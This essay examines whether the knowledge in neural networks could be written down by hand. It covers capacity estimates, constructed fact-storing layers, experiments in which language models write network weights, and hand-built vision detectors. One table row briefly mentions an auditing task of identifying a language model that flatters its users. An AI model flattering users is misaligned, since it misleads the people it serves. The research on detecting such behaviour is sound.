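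Even that range is a long extrapolation, because the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi also uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Its predecessor of the same size, Kimi K3, uses 16 of 896 at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture of 32 experts stored 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary model, and the loss could be larger with 896.

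### Why the totals are so far apart

| What the estimate counts | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| What a speaker has learned about English | 12.5 million | 1.6 MB |
| A program for the imitation game | 1 billion | 125 MB |
| Facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks | under 14 billion | under 1.75 GB |
| Capacity of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2 bits per weight | 5.6 trillion | 700 GB |

The largest total is about 450,000 times the smallest. Much of the gap comes from counting different things. The smallest covers only knowledge of the English language, not knowledge of the world. Kimi also handles code and pictures, and covers far more subjects than any one person knows.

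Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, the third figure in the table, makes the gap harder to explain. If they are right, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks, and Kimi has 400 times as many parameters. Other estimates are much higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters if training went through the facts 100 times. These totals depend heavily on what counts as a fact and how often training repeats it.

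Some of a large model's capacity probably goes to waste. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies in their training data with seven times as much useless text, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge if each fact appeared 100 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, like the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss to a factor of two. A person who chose which facts to write would avoid most of this waste. So 5.6 trillion bits is a poor estimate of how much a person would have to write, though the true figure could still be enormous.

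Even the full 5.6 trillion bits could now be produced. Writing them at Turing's pace would take 22 million working years. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per character, and a language model might write 400 characters a second, so a thousand copies could write 5.6 trillion characters in a little over five months. The program's length is therefore a much weaker objection than it was when people had to do the typing. The AI models would still need the right knowledge to write down, and a person or another system would have to check the result.

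### Looking for rules behind the facts

A writer could write much less if the stored knowledge followed rules. Allen-Zhu and Li chose almost every detail of their invented biographies at random, but each person works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. There are only 263 employers, so a writer could state 263 locations and one rule instead of up to 20 million places of work. The birth dates are random, so no such rule could shorten that list.

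In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, stores the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Pythia continues with "basketball". The early attention layers combine "Michael" and "Jordan" at one position. Five MLP layers then turn the pair into a list of numbers from which a weighted sum can identify the sport, and later attention heads carry the answer to the end of the prompt. When Nanda and colleagues removed almost everything except the five MLP layers, what remained still got 86% of the sports right on a filtered set of athletes.

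They couldn't explain how those five layers work, and essentially gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person. Their results counted against the idea that the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code and the rest look up the sport for that code. If that were right, a test for the sport should do no better than guessing partway through, but its accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer.

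In hindsight, the team thought there might be nothing simpler to find. A network that solves a problem by a general method has intermediate results that researchers can look for. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help you work out that George Brett plays baseball. Each fact has to be stored separately, and nothing in training favors storing it tidily. Small networks that the team trained on random pairings were no easier to understand, even though they knew every pairing.

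They didn't rule out a simpler account. They studied only one kind of fact, and 1,500 examples are few for five layers with about 10,000 units each. Later work has made recall look more complicated. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models add the outputs of several independent mechanisms, each of which makes the right answer more likely. Some of the attention heads extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks about something else.

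Nanda and colleagues failed to explain how the network stores which sport each athlete plays. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to read a model's knowledge from its weights, but it matters much less to someone who wants to write that knowledge down, because they don't need to copy the network's storage method. Choosing one of three sports for each of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes, plus the list of names. Anyone could write this table in a spreadsheet, and Nanda and colleagues had it before they started.

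### Building a layer that stores facts

Researchers can now put a table like this into an MLP layer without ordinary training. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of keys, such as countries, and a value for each, such as its capital. Each key and value has its own vector, which is a list of numbers. The layer receives a key's vector and outputs another vector, g. Multiplying g by a possible value's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives that value's score. The layer has stored the fact if the right value gets the highest score.

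A simple example shows how weights can hold the table. Suppose each key is a vector that represents a pair of positions, with 1 at one position, −1 at the other and 0 everywhere else. With three positions, the key for positions 1 and 2 is (1, −1, 0), and the layer should output 7 for it.

1. One part of the layer replaces negative entries with zero, which gives (1, 0, 0).
2. Another part multiplies the key by a matrix with −7 in row 1, column 2 and 0 in row 1, column 1. The first entry of the result is (−7) × (−1) = 7.
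3. The layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which leaves (7, 0, 0), and adds up the entries to get 7.

The matrix is simply the table with its signs reversed, and a person could read every entry.

For real keys, which are less tidy, Dugan and colleagues set the weights of the first part at random and leave them fixed. Each fact then gives one linear equation for the remaining weights, and standard algebra solves all the equations at once. A solution exists for almost any set of keys if the matrix has at least as many entries as there are facts.

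Doing this separately for every number in the output vector would waste a lot of space. Dugan and colleagues instead have the layer produce a much shorter code, which a random matrix then expands to full length. Random matrices roughly preserve the angles between vectors, so the right value still gets the highest score. The code's length only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible values. In theory, storing F facts with V possible values takes at least F log₂ V bits, which is about 2.5 megabytes for a million facts with a million possible values. When the value vectors are well separated, the size of the constructed layer grows at the same rate as this minimum.

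Trained layers still needed about 20 times fewer parameters than the constructed ones to store the same facts. Dugan and colleagues also had to change the transformer's design in several ways before it could use a constructed layer, and they trained the parts around that layer. The one-layer transformer could then recall the facts with over 99% accuracy. When they replaced the layer with one holding different facts about authors and books, the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, and its error on other words rose by only about 3%. A newer construction, in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), needs 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier ones when a transformer has to use the facts.

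The models are small and the tasks artificial, but the results suggest that storing facts is close to a solved problem. The method doesn't cover choosing the facts. Dugan and colleagues mostly tested it on random pairings, and it would store a false fact, such as Washington being the capital of France, as exactly as a true one. Outside the simplest cases, people can't read the weights, because some are random and the rest come from solving thousands of equations together. They can still read and correct the list of facts that went in.

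### Rules, exceptions and faint patterns

Most of what people know about language is a mixture of rules and lists. Shaw and colleagues use a measure that suits such mixtures, called a two-part code. It adds the length of a model (the rules) to the length of whatever the model fails to predict (the exceptions).

As a rough illustration, listing the past tense of 10,000 English verbs at 20 bits each would take 200,000 bits. A rule for adding "-ed", with its spelling changes, might take 1,000 bits. If 200 verbs are irregular, identifying each takes about 13 bits and giving its form takes another 20, or 6,600 bits for all 200. The rule and its exceptions together take 7,600 bits, about 1/26 the length of the list.

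Someone writing rules by hand may even find some that training misses. Shaw and colleagues built a compact transformer by hand for an algorithmic task, and their measure correctly ranked it above longer solutions. But when they used standard training methods to minimise the same measure from random starting weights, they found nothing as compact. A trained network can therefore be much larger than the knowledge in it requires, at least for exact algorithms. Whether this is also true of language is unknown.

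Large language models must contain many general patterns, because they can memorise only a tiny fraction of their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in 2,000. In their experiments, models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns. Nobody has measured how much of a large model's capacity goes to patterns and how much to separate facts.

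Faint patterns cause a writer the most trouble. An athlete's name gives a slight clue to their sport, since some names are more common in countries where one sport is popular. Suppose such clues raised the chance of the most likely sport from a third to a half, with the other two sports equally likely. That would save 0.085 bits per athlete, or 127 bits for all 1,500. A rule longer than 16 characters would take up more space than it saved. For a million athletes, the same rule would save about 85,000 bits and be well worth including. Language is full of clues like this that help very little in any one sentence but are useful across billions. Gradient descent picks them up without anyone noticing them, whereas a writer has to find each one and judge whether it is worth stating.

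## What happens when an AI writes the knowledge into the weights

Turing's billion bits would have taken sixty programmers their whole careers to write, and Cyc's staff wrote assertions for almost forty years. A language model writes far faster than people, and it has already learned many of the faint patterns that a person would have to find one at a time. The newest argument for writing knowledge down is therefore that a language model could do the writing. In November 2026, several research groups had language models fill in the weights of other networks, first for small games and then for school science questions and short texts.

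### Weight-space programming

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) ran the first of these experiments, described in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reason about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and set the weights to match. Astra couldn't run any training. The researchers called this weight-space programming and predicted that language models would soon do the work of the simple update rules that adjust weights during training.

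Astra had much more help with some tasks than with others. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, compared the experiments to a magic show in which the magician does one trick by several methods, so that each performance seems to rule out the explanation of the last. He went through what Astra could use each time. The main experiments were these:

| Task | Could Astra run Python? | Could it run the network? | Result |
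|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | no | no | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape a network draws | no | no | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | no | no, but it saw a recording of one failure | success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks for three small games | no | no | beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Write a network for Go on a small board | yes | up to 50 times | beat trained networks |
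| Pick out a language model that flatters its users | yes | no | failed |
| Make the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics | yes | up to 50 times | score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Do the same for Gemma 3 270M | yes | up to 50 times | failed |

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thought that the experiments with and without code should be treated separately. In Go, Astra's network won 70–79% of its games against a trained network of the same size when Astra could make 50 trial runs, but only 26–43% when it couldn't make any (Maier, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*).

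Naming a game from a network's weights is a useful skill for an auditor, but it doesn't show that anyone can write knowledge down. The game networks and the improvement to Qwen look more relevant, because in both cases Astra changed what a network could do.

### The program inside the Breakout network

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing into a wall of bricks. Astra received the rules and source code of a miniature version and had to write all 20,486 weights of a network in a single reply. The network scored 517. Takehi and colleagues trained a network of the same design by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and it scored 25 after 500 million steps. On the other two games, the networks trained for that long did better than Astra's.

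Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The researchers also made mirror-image and upside-down versions of the game, to check that Astra wasn't remembering a network from its training data. Its standard network scored almost nothing on these versions, but the networks it wrote for them averaged 515. The comparison with training is less impressive than it looks, because another team's carefully tuned run of the same training method reached about 679, though possibly under different scoring.

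Astra's original network had 815 nonzero weights and used 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of those weights were very large, up to 1,000, which made units switch fully on or off. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and a typical weight is about 0.08. The written network therefore looked like a compiled program. The Turing researchers tested this by asking Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to turn a Breakout network back into Python. Both models could study the weights and the rules of the game but couldn't run the network.

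Both Python programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. The programs also show the same mechanism. The network ignores the bricks and moves the paddle to where the ball will land. Two units register the ball's direction, four others work out the landing spot, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and the second layer steers the paddle there.

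Language models could write such programs before they could put them into weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31. Even Astra's networks keep just half to two thirds of the score of its own Python programs. What Astra added was the skill of a compiler, and it could also write the program that a compiler needs. Both are real advances, but Breakout has a short program, and in this version the input even labels the ball and the paddle. The game says little about tasks for which nobody knows a program. (On handwritten digits, Astra did much worse.)

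### Why the edit to Qwen worked

The improvement to Qwen3.5-0.8B looks more like added knowledge, because a score on mathematics problems rose sixfold. This small model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Astra wrote a few short texts with and without repetition and compared their effects on Qwen's residual stream. Repetition shifted the stream in a consistent direction. Astra then edited 131,072 weights in two MLP layers, or 0.016% of the model, so that the layers pushed the stream in the opposite direction. Afterwards, only 33% of answers reached the length limit.

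Qwen's score rose because it finished more of its answers. Before the edit, about 7% of them finished and 7.9% of the problems counted as correct. After it, about 67% finished and 48.1% were correct. The share of finished answers that were correct did not increase. Qwen's score for following instructions also rose, from 21% to 62.3%, as one would expect if looping had been spoiling those answers too. Maier points to Gemma 3 270M as a good control. Gemma rarely loops, and Astra could raise its mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

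Other researchers showed that the method was also familiar. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW and three colleagues, 2026) proves that the edit is a special case of activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction while it runs. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports the same result from a standard optimisation method. That method took about a minute per run, whereas Astra had spent about eight hours, and it changed an eighth as many weights.

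An AI that can do this unaided is valuable, but Qwen had already learned the mathematics. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes some tasks that require an edit to unlock a skill the model already has, and others that require knowledge it never learned. The benchmark assumes that the second kind is impossible, so its results can't establish this. They do show that current models struggle to tell the two kinds apart by examining the weights. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 out of 1 at writing small networks from scratch, but 0.49 at recognising impossible edits, which is about the same as guessing.

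### A table of science facts

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, ran a more direct test of written knowledge. They had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol write weights for answering ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Each model saw ten questions with their answers and could run code but couldn't train anything. The test had 3,530 other questions, each with four options.

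In some runs, the AI writers had to fill in the weights of an existing design, such as a transformer. When they could choose the design instead, all three built a table of facts and a fixed procedure for looking things up in it. Claude explained that without training, the only way to get knowledge into the model was to write it in, and that short factual sentences were the easiest to write and check.

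Claude's first table had 4,288 rows, each made from a sentence such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". A word list groups 361,150 words into 3,368 concepts. For example, "bird", "birds" and "bird's" are one concept, and "larger", "bigger" and "big" are another. Each row has a number for every concept. A typical fact involves about seven concepts, so nearly all the numbers are zero. The nonzero numbers are larger for rarer concepts.

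Let kᵢ be the row for fact i, q the concepts in the question, and o the concepts that appear in an option but not in the question. The main part of the option's score is

s = maxᵢ (kᵢ · q)(kᵢ · o).

The first product measures how well the fact matches the question, and the second how well it matches the option. The two are multiplied, so a fact scores zero unless it matches both. Each option's score is that of its highest-scoring fact.

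One test question was "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", with the options "larger feet", "bigger eyes", "longer beaks" and "hollow bones". Suppose for simplicity that every concept has a weight of 1.

1. The fact about hollow bones shares "bird" and "fly" with the question, so the first product is 2.
2. It shares "hollow" and "bones" with the last option, so the second product is also 2, and the score is 2 × 2 = 4.
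3. A fact about birds with webbed feet would share only "bird" with the question and "feet" with the first option, and would score 1 × 1 = 1.

With Claude's real weights, the fact about hollow bones scored 70. The best facts for the other options, about webbed feet, owls' eyes and a bird's beak, scored between 13 and 22. The full procedure then makes smaller adjustments, such as adding credit for the next-best facts and reversing scores for questions containing "not", but "hollow bones" still scores highest by a wide margin.

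The procedure compares every question with every fact, so searching the table takes longer as it grows. Ok and Lee designed a faster version that takes the 16 strongest concepts in a question, forms all 120 pairs, and looks up a stored row for each pair. For the question about birds, the pair "adaptation" and "fly" leads to a row that contains "hollow" and "bones". The time per question no longer depends on the number of facts, and the best models of this kind were about as accurate as the original tables.

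### How much science the table knew

The writers could revise their tables over several rounds. Claude did best, and its results are below, with the harder questions listed separately. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch on 3,358 questions | 31.2% | 27.0% | 29.8% |
| Small transformer with Claude's weights | 40.0% | 28.2% | 36.1% |
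| Claude's first table | 59.0% | 34.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude's fifth table | 62.6% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 87.0% | 72.1% | 82.1% |

The first table cost $29 to produce, or about 0.7 cents per fact. Each of Cyc's assertions cost about a thousand times as much. Claude's text overlapped with the test questions no more than with comparable questions it had never seen, and removing the overlapping lines hardly changed the score, so copying doesn't explain the result.

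Most of the tables' success came from the facts in them. Ok and Lee ran BM25, a standard keyword search, over the text that Claude wrote for its fifth-round tables. The search got 48.4% of the questions right and the tables averaged 54.1%, so Claude's scoring added less than six points.

Claude wrote a similar list of facts for its small transformers, but they averaged only 36.1%, while the same keyword search got 44.1% from that text. Ok and Lee suspect interference between facts. A table gives each concept its own column, whereas a small transformer must store many facts in overlapping lists of numbers, so looking one up also retrieves parts of others. In a related task, Claude had fitted about 2,800 answer words into 58 dimensions. On Claude's own practice questions, its scoring rule reached 0.37 out of 1 without interference but only about 0.24 inside the transformer. Trained networks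 also pack their knowledge tightly, but gradient descent adjusts all their weights together to limit the interference.

The gap to Qwen is large and is widest on the harder questions. A question counts as harder in ARC only if two simple programs, one of them a text search, both got it wrong. Such questions were always going to be hard for a lookup table. Some require combining two facts or comparing options that are all partly true, and Ok and Lee acknowledge that none of their tables chains facts across steps. Four rounds of revision multiplied the cost by five and raised the score on the harder questions by only 3.6 points.

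The tables also contained little knowledge outside the subject their writers had prepared for. Claude's fifth table scored 50.1% on SciQ, another set of school science questions. On MMLU, which goes up to professional law and medicine, the tables scored about 25%, the same as guessing. This isn't strong evidence against writing such knowledge down, because nobody had asked Claude to write any law or medicine, but it does show that a written table doesn't help with subjects nobody wrote about.

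Ok and Lee also gave the AI writers pretrained models to edit, but the writers could do little for models that already had some science knowledge. In 48 of 87 runs, the writer changed less than 1% of the weights, and in 43 of those the score stayed within one point of its starting value. In 30 other runs, the writer replaced the model's own workings, nearly always with a set of written facts or rules. It never did this to a model that already scored above 72%.

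### Language without answer options

Multiple-choice questions are easier for a lookup table because the right answer is among the options. Claude's models did less well without options. On SciQ with the options removed, Claude's own design scored 19.0 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer, while a simple method that repeats the answer to the most similar training question scored 17.0. Claude did better on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, scoring 42.3 compared with 16.1 for a transformer trained from scratch on the same task.

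Ok and Lee also asked for a language model that just continues text, without naming a test. Each AI writer guessed how the researchers would test its model and designed it for that. The models differed quite a bit from run to run and scored lower than models written for a named task. General language modeling has no such target, and it is the capability that hand specification would most need to cover.

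The knowledge needed to sort texts by topic is much easier to write down. In the AG News task, a network sorts news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. Claude wrote networks without using any data that got about 84% right, and networks trained from random weights needed thousands of labelled articles to match that. Words such as "goalkeeper" and "shareholders" usually identify the topic, and Claude could list many of them. So a writer that knows the language can greatly reduce the labelling needed, at least where single words carry most of the information.

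*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* compares language tasks directly with exact algorithms. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a small transformer to fill in and let it revise the weights 30 to 50 times. After each attempt, Claude saw its accuracy on 200 examples. They used 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, and four language tasks:

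- sorting questions into six types by what they ask for, such as a person or a number
- deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither

Claude got every hidden test example right in all 26 runs on the algorithmic tasks. On three of the four language tasks, it did better than always giving the most common answer. The exception was recognising paraphrases, the task that depends least on single words.

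The sizes of the networks differed too. On the algorithmic tasks, Claude usually had a working network within the first tenth of its attempts, then spent the rest shrinking it, from about 3,400 weights to about 200 on average. The language networks kept improving for about three quarters of the run and stayed at around 190,000 weights. This is what one would expect if the algorithmic tasks have short descriptions and the language tasks don't, but there may be smaller language networks that Claude didn't find.

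Claude's best network for film reviews has one unit for each of 1,515 word patterns that Claude wrote by hand. If "good" appears, the matching unit adds positive evidence. An attention layer then checks the earlier words for one such as "not" and, if it finds one, makes that evidence negative. The last layer adds up the evidence. The rule handles "not a good film" correctly, but it would presumably misread "not only funny but moving". Someone could add an exception for "not only", and then another for the next phrase the network misreads. The builders of expert systems worked this way, although Claude can do it much faster.

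### Where the knowledge came from

The obvious objection is that Claude and Astra learned what they know from data. The answers to ten four-option questions contain only 20 bits of information. Nearly everything else in Claude's science table came from Claude's weights, which gradient descent had set using an enormous amount of text. On this view, Claude converted learned knowledge from one form to another, so the table is not an alternative to learning.

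The objection is correct that the knowledge came from a trained model. These experiments don't bring us closer to building AI without training, because a far larger trained model has to do the writing. But human writers learned what they know too. Mycin's rules came from doctors who had spent years with patients, and nobody thinks this makes Mycin a trained system. A component is hand-specified if somebody stated its behaviour, wherever they got the knowledge, so Claude's science table qualifies.

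Transcription also bears on Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, as when a cyclist can't explain balance. Claude evidently could state some of what it had learned, including thousands of facts about science and word patterns that carry positive or negative feeling. But it seems to have left out most of its knowledge. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got about 96% of ARC's harder questions right. Claude Opus 5.5 is a much stronger model, yet its best table got 37.8%.

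The loss has two plausible explanations. Claude may not have written enough, since $144 pays for writing down only a small part of what it knows. Or the missing knowledge may be judgements about how to read a question and weigh its options, which don't fit into rows of facts. The small gains from later rounds suggest the second explanation, but five rounds are a short trial. A run with a thousand times the budget would be much more informative, particularly if it let Claude choose a richer format than a table.

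The film review experiment shows how a written description can leave out knowledge. The researchers had Claude describe each finished network in at most 200 words, then gave only that description and the task to a fresh session of Claude, which rebuilt the network. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks lost only about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Two hundred words can't list 1,515 word patterns, so the new session must have supplied most of them itself. The description was enough only for a reader who already knew which English words are complimentary, and a compiler would have had almost nothing to work with.

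Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, tested whether a language model could go beyond transcription. He showed a model a small table of data and asked it to work out the pattern and write the weights of a network that would predict new rows. The model couldn't run code or test the network. He generated nine new datasets for the test because language models can recite some famous ones.

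The language model's network matched the best answer wherever that answer was a simple weighted sum. On three datasets with more complicated patterns, it did as well as the noise in the data allowed, and on two of these it beat every fitted model in the comparison, including the same network trained by gradient descent. The model failed on two other datasets because it analyzed the columns one at a time, while the pattern depended on a combination of several columns. A different language model solved one of those two. Another wrote networks that did worse than always guessing the average, although it had predicted that they would be good.

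A language model can find a pattern that is new to it and write that pattern directly into weights. This answers the narrow version of the objection, that a model can only copy out what training taught it. But the model still got the pattern from data, using reasoning instead of gradient descent, so the networks it writes are not hand-specified in the strict sense. The datasets also had at most a few hundred rows, which fit into a single prompt. Nobody has shown that the same approach would work for the billions of sentences needed to detect faint patterns of language.

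A language model can also write only the procedure for counting statistics in a large body of text. Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, had a language model write a program that turned 31.8 billion tokens of text into tables of statistics. These tables make up 97% of the finished model's stored weights, and gradient descent trained the rest. The finished model predicted text better than a model of matched size without tables. The tables' content still came from the text, as it did in the counted table of Magnusson and colleagues.

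### Reading and correcting what the AI wrote

Transcription would be worth doing even if it added no knowledge, because people can read and correct a table of facts far more easily than a trained network. At ten seconds per fact, someone could check all 4,288 facts in Claude's first table in about 12 hours. They could also trace most of the answers to a single line in the table. When Ok and Lee kept only the best-matching fact for each option and removed every other part of the score, accuracy fell only from 50.8% to 49.1%.

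Corrections to Claude's tables also stay local, but hand-written weights aren't automatically easy to edit, even when every fact behind them is in plain English. Ok and Lee deleted 40 random lines from each of several models, one at a time, and rebuilt the model after each deletion. Removing a line changed about one answer out of 3,530 in Claude's tables, and an average of 4.8 in one of the transformers Claude wrote. In another, the average was 1,351, because the program that built the weights drew all its random codes from one sequence, so deleting a line shifted every code after it.

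Kim tested corrections on a larger scale by adding 10,000 facts, one after another, to a separate layer of the language model. The model then correctly answered 99.9% of questions about those facts and 97.4% of rephrased questions, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Each fact took 12 milliseconds to add and required no training. When Kim used ordinary fine-tuning instead, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the facts and became almost useless at predicting text.

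The tables are easy to correct partly because the single best-matching fact usually settles the answer, which gives Claude's facts fewer ways to interfere with one another than XCON's rules had. One fact can still affect which others match, because the best-matching facts add their concepts to a second search. A table that relied more on combining facts might answer more of the harder ARC questions, but a mistake in one line could then affect many more answers. The word lists already have this problem to some extent, because many facts depend on the same words. In one of the faster tables, deleting one line that assigns words to concepts changed 23 answers, and deleting another changed 30.

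A person can also read a line without being able to judge whether it is right. A biologist can confirm that birds have hollow bones, but nobody can tell by looking whether "charming" should count for slightly more than "pleasant" in a film review. An AI that sets thousands of such numbers could get many of them slightly wrong. The only practical check is to test the network on real reviews, which again requires data.

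## Whether perception can be written by hand

Every number in Claude's film review network relates to a word, so a reader who doubts the score for "charming" knows what it refers to. A writer has much less to work with in vision. A network receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 of them. A person can write "hollow bones make birds light", but nobody can write a similar sentence about the red value in row 12, column 20, because that pixel may show an ear in one photograph of a dog and a lawn in the next. If the dog moves one pixel to the left, a large share of the values change, but the right answer stays the same.

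Ok and Lee think their AI writers did badly with images because words and concepts have meanings that a language model can state, while a filter's values at particular pixels don't. This is too strong for the simplest visual features, since people have set pixel weights by hand for decades. It is more plausible for a network's higher layers, which have to combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects.

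### Edges

An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply, and a detector for one needs only two weights. For each inner pixel in a row with brightness 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, the detector multiplies the left neighbour by −1 and the right neighbour by 1, then adds the two. The results are 0, 80, 80 and 0, so it responds only where dark meets light. Together the weights clearly measure the difference in brightness between a pixel's two neighbours, though either weight alone means little.

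A Gabor filter is a more careful version. It multiplies a pattern of stripes by a window that fades towards the edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx / λ),

where x and y are distances from the centre. This version picks out lines, and replacing the cosine with a sine picks out edges. Rotating the axes gives filters for other directions. The window size σ, the stripe spacing λ and the angle are enough to determine all 49 weights of a 7-by-7 filter, so the description is tiny.

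Training produces much the same filters. According to *Curve Detectors*, researchers widely agree that Gabor filters often form in the first layer of trained image networks. But trained first layers also contain other filters. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compares an ordinary network with one whose first-layer units had to be edge detectors. The ordinary network had units that detect a boundary between orange and blue regions, and many that detect a spot with a darker surround. The edge units gave the three colour channels nearly equal weight but covered a wider range of shapes.

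For about a decade, engineers built vision systems on hand-designed summaries of edges. David Lowe's SIFT, from 1999, divides the area around a point into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. HOG, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed in 2005 to find pedestrians, does something similar over a grid of small cells and describes a window of 64 by 128 pixels with 3,780 numbers. In both cases people chose the cells and directions but usually trained a classifier on the resulting numbers, so even when hand-designed features were at their height, they made up only the lower part of a vision system.

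Hand-designed features lost their place in 2012, at the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet, a trained convolutional network, missed 15.3% of the time, while the runner-up, which relied on SIFT and other hand-designed features, missed 26.2%. AlexNet's first layer was also full of edge filters, so the edge features people had written were not necessarily wrong. AlexNet had several more trained layers above that one, where its rivals had little, and the contest results don't establish which layers made the difference.

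### Layers fixed by mathematics

Scattering networks come closer to separating the two. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat and his colleagues derived their weights from a requirement, namely that moving or slightly stretching a picture should barely change the output. The first stage has three steps:

1. Filter the image with wavelets, which are patterns much like Gabor filters, at several sizes and angles.
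2. Keep the strength of each response and discard its sign.
3. Average the strengths over a small neighbourhood.

An edge that moves by one pixel still falls in nearly the same neighbourhood, so the average hardly changes. A second stage can apply wavelets to the strengths from step 2 before averaging, which recovers some of the detail that averaging loses.

*Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (2018) uses only the first stage, which turns a three-colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 75 numbers each. Each colour contributes 25 of those numbers, 24 from filters at three sizes and eight angles and one from a plain average. The output is about 39% as large as the input, and none of the weights that produce it are learned from photographs.

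In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko put trained layers on top of fixed ones like these. With a shallow trained stack that used very small windows, the network matched AlexNet on ImageNet. With ten layers of a ResNet, a more modern design, the error fell to 11.4%, comparable to a fully trained 18-layer ResNet. They concluded that the early layers of an image network don't necessarily need to be learned. The hybrids also did better than fully trained networks on small subsets of the training pictures, as one would hope, since written knowledge matters most when there are few examples to learn from.

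The 18-layer ResNet was a modest target, though. A group of larger trained ResNets had already reached 3.6% error in 2015, and *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) reports that a significant gap between hybrids and fully trained networks remained after several more years of work. The trained layers also had to learn some geometry that the designers had left out. Oyallon and colleagues found that the first trained layers in the shallow version had learned to treat rotated patterns alike.

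People could write edge detectors by hand, as they could convolution, because a symmetry applies to every picture. No such rule distinguishes dogs from buses, so the layers after edge detection are better evidence of how far hand specification can go.

### Writing a curve detector

The best-known attempt to go beyond edges began with InceptionV1, an image network that Google trained on ImageNet photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in the network that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. When the researchers slowly rotated a picture of a curve, one unit's response weakened as the next one's strengthened.

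The weights between units turned out to be interpretable. For example, a unit that detects arches has positive weights from detectors for climbing lines on the left, level lines at the top and descending lines on the right. The line detectors similarly combine detectors for shorter lines, which in turn combine Gabor filters.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by writing the circuit themselves. Olah set the weights without copying them from InceptionV1. According to his slides for *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), a small Python program filled in hundreds of units across five layers. The complete circuit has around 50,000 weights, but the program could be short because each family of units repeats one pattern at different angles. For example, rotating the detector for an arch gives the detector for a bowl. By one estimate, this symmetry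 reduced the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

The researchers then showed artificial curves to both sets of detectors. The hand-written detectors responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and angles.

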